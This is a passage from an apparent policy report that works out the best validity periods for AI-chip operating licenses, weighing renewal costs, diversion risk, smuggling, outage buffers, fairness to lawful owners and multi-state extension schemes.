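The value of a should also include the cost of failed renewals. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip training job, the expiry of one chip's license wasted about 4,200 chip-hours, worth $8,400 at $2 an hour. This loss adds less than a cent to the cost of each renewal if one renewal in a million fails permanently, and 84 cents if one in 10,000 does. Counting only this cost, the best license duration is 2.5 days at the lower failure rate and 25 days at the higher one. An issuer that wants short licenses should therefore make renewal reliable first.

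### When each renewal includes a check

The formula changes if the issuer also checks each chip at renewal. A diverted chip then runs for T(1/p − 1/2) days on average, where p is the chance that a check catches it. If λ now stands for the yearly chance that someone diverts the chip, whether or not the issuer would otherwise have found out, then

T* = √(365a ÷ (λh(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose a renewal with its check costs $1, and λ and h are still 2% and $48. If every check catches a diverted chip, the best duration is again 28 days. If half do, it falls to 16 days, and if only one in ten does, it falls to about six. The best duration is shorter when checks are weaker because the issuer needs more chances to catch the chip.

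This assumes that each check is independent and costs no more than $1. A location measurement might be that cheap, but an inspection would not. If sending an inspector costs $10 per chip and catches half of diverted chips, the best duration is about 50 days.

### When outages or chip memory decide

The formula does not count the harm from issuer outages, and a license with no renewal window would have no outage buffer. Suppose the issuer decides that chips must survive an outage of B days. It can set the renewal window to B, so that chips renew every T − B days. The duration with the lowest cost is then

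T* = B + √(730a ÷ (λh))

The issuer adds the required buffer to the license length calculated earlier. With renewals at $0.05 each, a four-day buffer raises the best length from six days to about ten, and a ten-day buffer raises it to about 16. With the ten-day buffer, a chip that is refused renewal still runs for at least ten days, however cheap renewal becomes. To stop chips faster, the issuer would have to reduce the buffer it needs, for example by adding backup servers.

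The buffer matters much less for a small disconnected site where each renewal costs $10. A four-day buffer increases the best duration from 87 days to 91.

Chip memory sets a lower limit on the time between renewals. The chip with 100 spare fuses in the earlier example must wait at least 18 days on average, so it cannot renew every six days even if that would be cheapest. With a four-day buffer, its shortest license would last 22 days, or longer if restarts also use up fuses. The 28-day and 87-day answers exceed the limit.

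### Licenses and the length of a training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI chips as thousands of chips running for multiple months. This definition sets the scope of the study and is not a measurement of how long training runs last. Meta's record of interruptions during Llama 3 training covers 54 days, which is roughly consistent with that definition.

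A chip can renew its license while it works, so a lawful owner does not need a license that lasts the whole training run. With 30-day licenses and a ten-day renewal window, each chip would renew four or five times in a 90-day run. A license covering the whole run would help only at a site that could not receive any messages until the run ended.

For a holder of diverted chips, however, the length of the run matters a great deal. If the holder starts a 60-day run on the day the issuer decides to refuse renewal, no chip can finish it under a license of 30 days or less. Under a 90-day license with a 30-day window, each chip has between 30 and 90 days left, so half of them can run for the full 60 days, and under a one-year license all of them can.

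Chips that stop early may still contribute most of the work. On 90-day licenses, a cluster of 10,000 chips has about 600,000 chip-days left when renewal is refused, enough for a 60-day run on 10,000 chips. If the renewal dates are staggered and the holder can continue with fewer chips as licenses run out, the run could still finish by day 90.

A holder will usually start a run before the refusal, so the detection lag also counts. In the next table, the holder starts a 60-day run on the day of diversion, and the issuer refuses 30 days later.

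| Validity period (T) | Average time the chips run | Average share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30.7 days | 51% |
| 7 days | 34.7 days | 58% |
| 30 days | 50 days | 83% |
| 90 days | At least 60 days | 100% |

With a lag of 60 days or more, the run finishes under every license in the table, so even a short license prevents only the holder's next run. If a run is stopped at 58%, the holder can resume it from a saved checkpoint on other chips.

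The duration matters more if the issuer wants to stop training everywhere at once. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses broadly if a leading AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. His 2025 paper gives the example of a laboratory discovering that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can design biological weapons. The issuer would not have to find anyone in such an emergency, so there would be no detection lag. With weekly licenses, every chip would stop within seven days. With 90-day licenses and a 30-day window, every chip could run for at least another 30 days, and three-quarters of a staggered fleet would still be running after 45 days. An issuer that wants licenses mainly for this purpose has a strong reason to make them short, even if it is slow to detect smuggling.

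### Shorter licenses for riskier chips

An issuer can give different owners different durations, and the formula gives shorter ones where the risk of diversion is higher. Suppose the yearly risk is 20% for newly delivered chips and 1% for chips that an inspector has seen installed. With renewals at $1 and harm at $48 a day, the best durations are about 9 days for the new chips and 39 days for the installed ones.

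The smuggling cases give some reason to think the risk is highest soon after delivery. In the New Jersey case, workers were relabeling servers 3 to 12 days after the front companies received them. An issuer might therefore give new chips weekly licenses for 90 days, then switch to 30-day licenses once it has verified that they have been installed. Each chip would renew its license about 33 times in its first year, compared with 18 times on 30-day licenses throughout and 78 times on weekly ones.

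Weekly licenses are useful during those 90 days only if the issuer also inspects the chips at least once or measures their location several times.

The issuer could also withhold the first full license until the chips are installed and the buyer has shown that they reached the right data center. This would work particularly well for resellers, who need to test chips but have no reason to train AI systems on them. An issuer could give each chip a four-hour license for testing. If thieves took 10,000 such chips, they would get less than 1,700 chip-days of use, compared with about 47,000 if the chips had weekly licenses and the issuer stopped renewing them at once.

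Some proposals also treat owners differently by country. O'Gara and colleagues say licenses may be particularly desirable for exports to countries with a higher risk of theft or re-export. Burga would vary the number of chips that can be imported without an export license, instead of the license duration. Under the export rules in force when he wrote, a company in a partially restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s or their equivalent each year without an export license. He proposed reducing this to 200 for certain countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the chips had certified security features. These could include location checks or a revocable operating license.

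Burga's proposal gives chipmakers a commercial reason to build more secure chips. Offering longer licenses for secure chips might do the same. Shorter licenses for chips with weak locks would offer little protection, however, because a thief who breaks the lock no longer needs a license. Limiting how many of these chips a risky buyer can import would reduce the harm even if every lock failed.

### Gaming the rules

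Rules that favor some owners also give smugglers a reason to try to qualify for the better terms. Burga notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online in hours or days, for as little as a few thousand dollars. If each company may import a certain number of chips, every new shell company increases the number the smuggler can import. Starting all new companies on short licenses avoids this problem, because a new shell company gets the least favorable terms.

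A patient smuggler could instead earn a longer license by behaving well. Moving from a weekly license to a 90-day one adds about 55 days to a chip's average residual life. At $48 a day, this is worth about $2,700 per chip, or $27 million for 10,000 chips. The smuggler could also earn money from lawful customers while waiting for the longer license. Capping licenses at 30 days would reduce the gain to about $7 million.

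To make this harder, an issuer could attach the longer duration to a chip at a particular site rather than to the company that owns it. A chip that moved or changed owners would return to weekly licenses until someone verified its new location. The issuer would still need checks between renewals to detect the move. Tying the duration to a site also would not expose an owner who keeps the chips in place but rents them to a forbidden customer.

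### Fairness to lawful owners

Most owners on short licenses will have done nothing wrong. If an issuer gives weekly licenses to every data center in Malaysia because smugglers have used some of them, an honest company there has a 2.3-day outage buffer, while a competitor elsewhere with 90-day licenses has 30 days. The honest company's customers might reasonably prefer the competitor. A new company would be at a similar disadvantage when competing with an established one, and might find it harder to build the record it needs for better terms.

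The issuer can reduce this disadvantage by changing the window as well as the duration. The weekly license with a five-day window described earlier would give the honest company a five-day buffer only if the company could renew every two days, which is unrealistic for a disconnected site.

Short licenses also leave less time to challenge a refusal. According to CSIS, a draft US bill would prohibit chip features that disable functionality without due process. A chip stops automatically when its operating license expires, so the owner needs a chance to respond before then. An owner on a weekly license with the standard window may have only 56 hours. If the issuer cannot hear appeals that quickly, it would need to sign temporary extensions while it considers them.

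A government could also shorten a particular customer's licenses for political reasons. Aarne and Petrie warn that device-specific operating licenses would give a government much more power over individual users. They suggest that chips could accept a license from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them withheld a license. This would protect owners well, but a smuggler would need to deceive only one state. A less drastic safeguard would be to publish the conditions for each duration, so that owners could check whether the issuer had applied them correctly.

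Both reports on flexible guarantees also describe a fallback that could make short licenses less harmful. When its current rules expire, a chip could return to a basic mode that allows only small clusters. A company with a few chips could then keep working through an outage, while a smuggler could not use thousands of chips for one training run. Aarne and Petrie compare this mode to a bill of rights for computing but expect it to be very difficult to build into early versions.

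### Changing the duration over time

The best duration may change as the system matures or the risks grow. Aarne and Petrie would begin with short firmware lifetimes because early firmware is likely to contain bugs, then lengthen them as the firmware becomes more stable. They might shorten them again if AI began to develop so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

This schedule suits firmware better than operating licenses. A new issuer's servers are also likely to have bugs at first, and with short licenses those bugs could stop lawful owners' chips. An issuer might therefore start with 90-day licenses and shorten them once renewal works reliably, as Let's Encrypt has done with web certificates. It could keep a separate, shorter deadline for firmware updates, but missing that deadline would also stop the chip, so the update system would have to be reliable from the start.

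Issuers can also lengthen license durations faster than they can shorten them. Petrie and colleagues want an interval that can be "tightened" or "loosened" as circumstances change. But if an issuer moves from 90-day licenses to weekly ones, a chip that renews as soon as its renewal window opens may take up to 60 days to receive its first weekly license. An owner who wants to delay the change can wait the full 90 days. An issuer that expects to need short licenses in an emergency therefore has to adopt them before the emergency.

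Extensions can also make the real duration longer than the stated one. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, several states would have to approve each firmware update, and all chips could stop if the states failed to agree on the next one. To prevent this, the plan allows some fraction of the states, such as a majority, to extend the current version. Aarne and Petrie point out that states could abuse extensions if very few signatures were enough. A state could agree to a stricter update in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old version and keep using it in some of its data centers. The chips could not detect that a newer update existed.

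Requiring more signatures makes such cheating harder, but it also lets a smaller group block an extension and threaten to stop everyone's chips. States could instead ask each chip to prove which version it is running. Aarne and Petrie expect that a cheating state might then claim the missing chips had been lost in transit. The other states could insist that nobody renew those chips' operating licenses. Under a weekly license, they would know after seven days that any missing chip with an intact lock had stopped, but under a one-year license they might have to wait a year.
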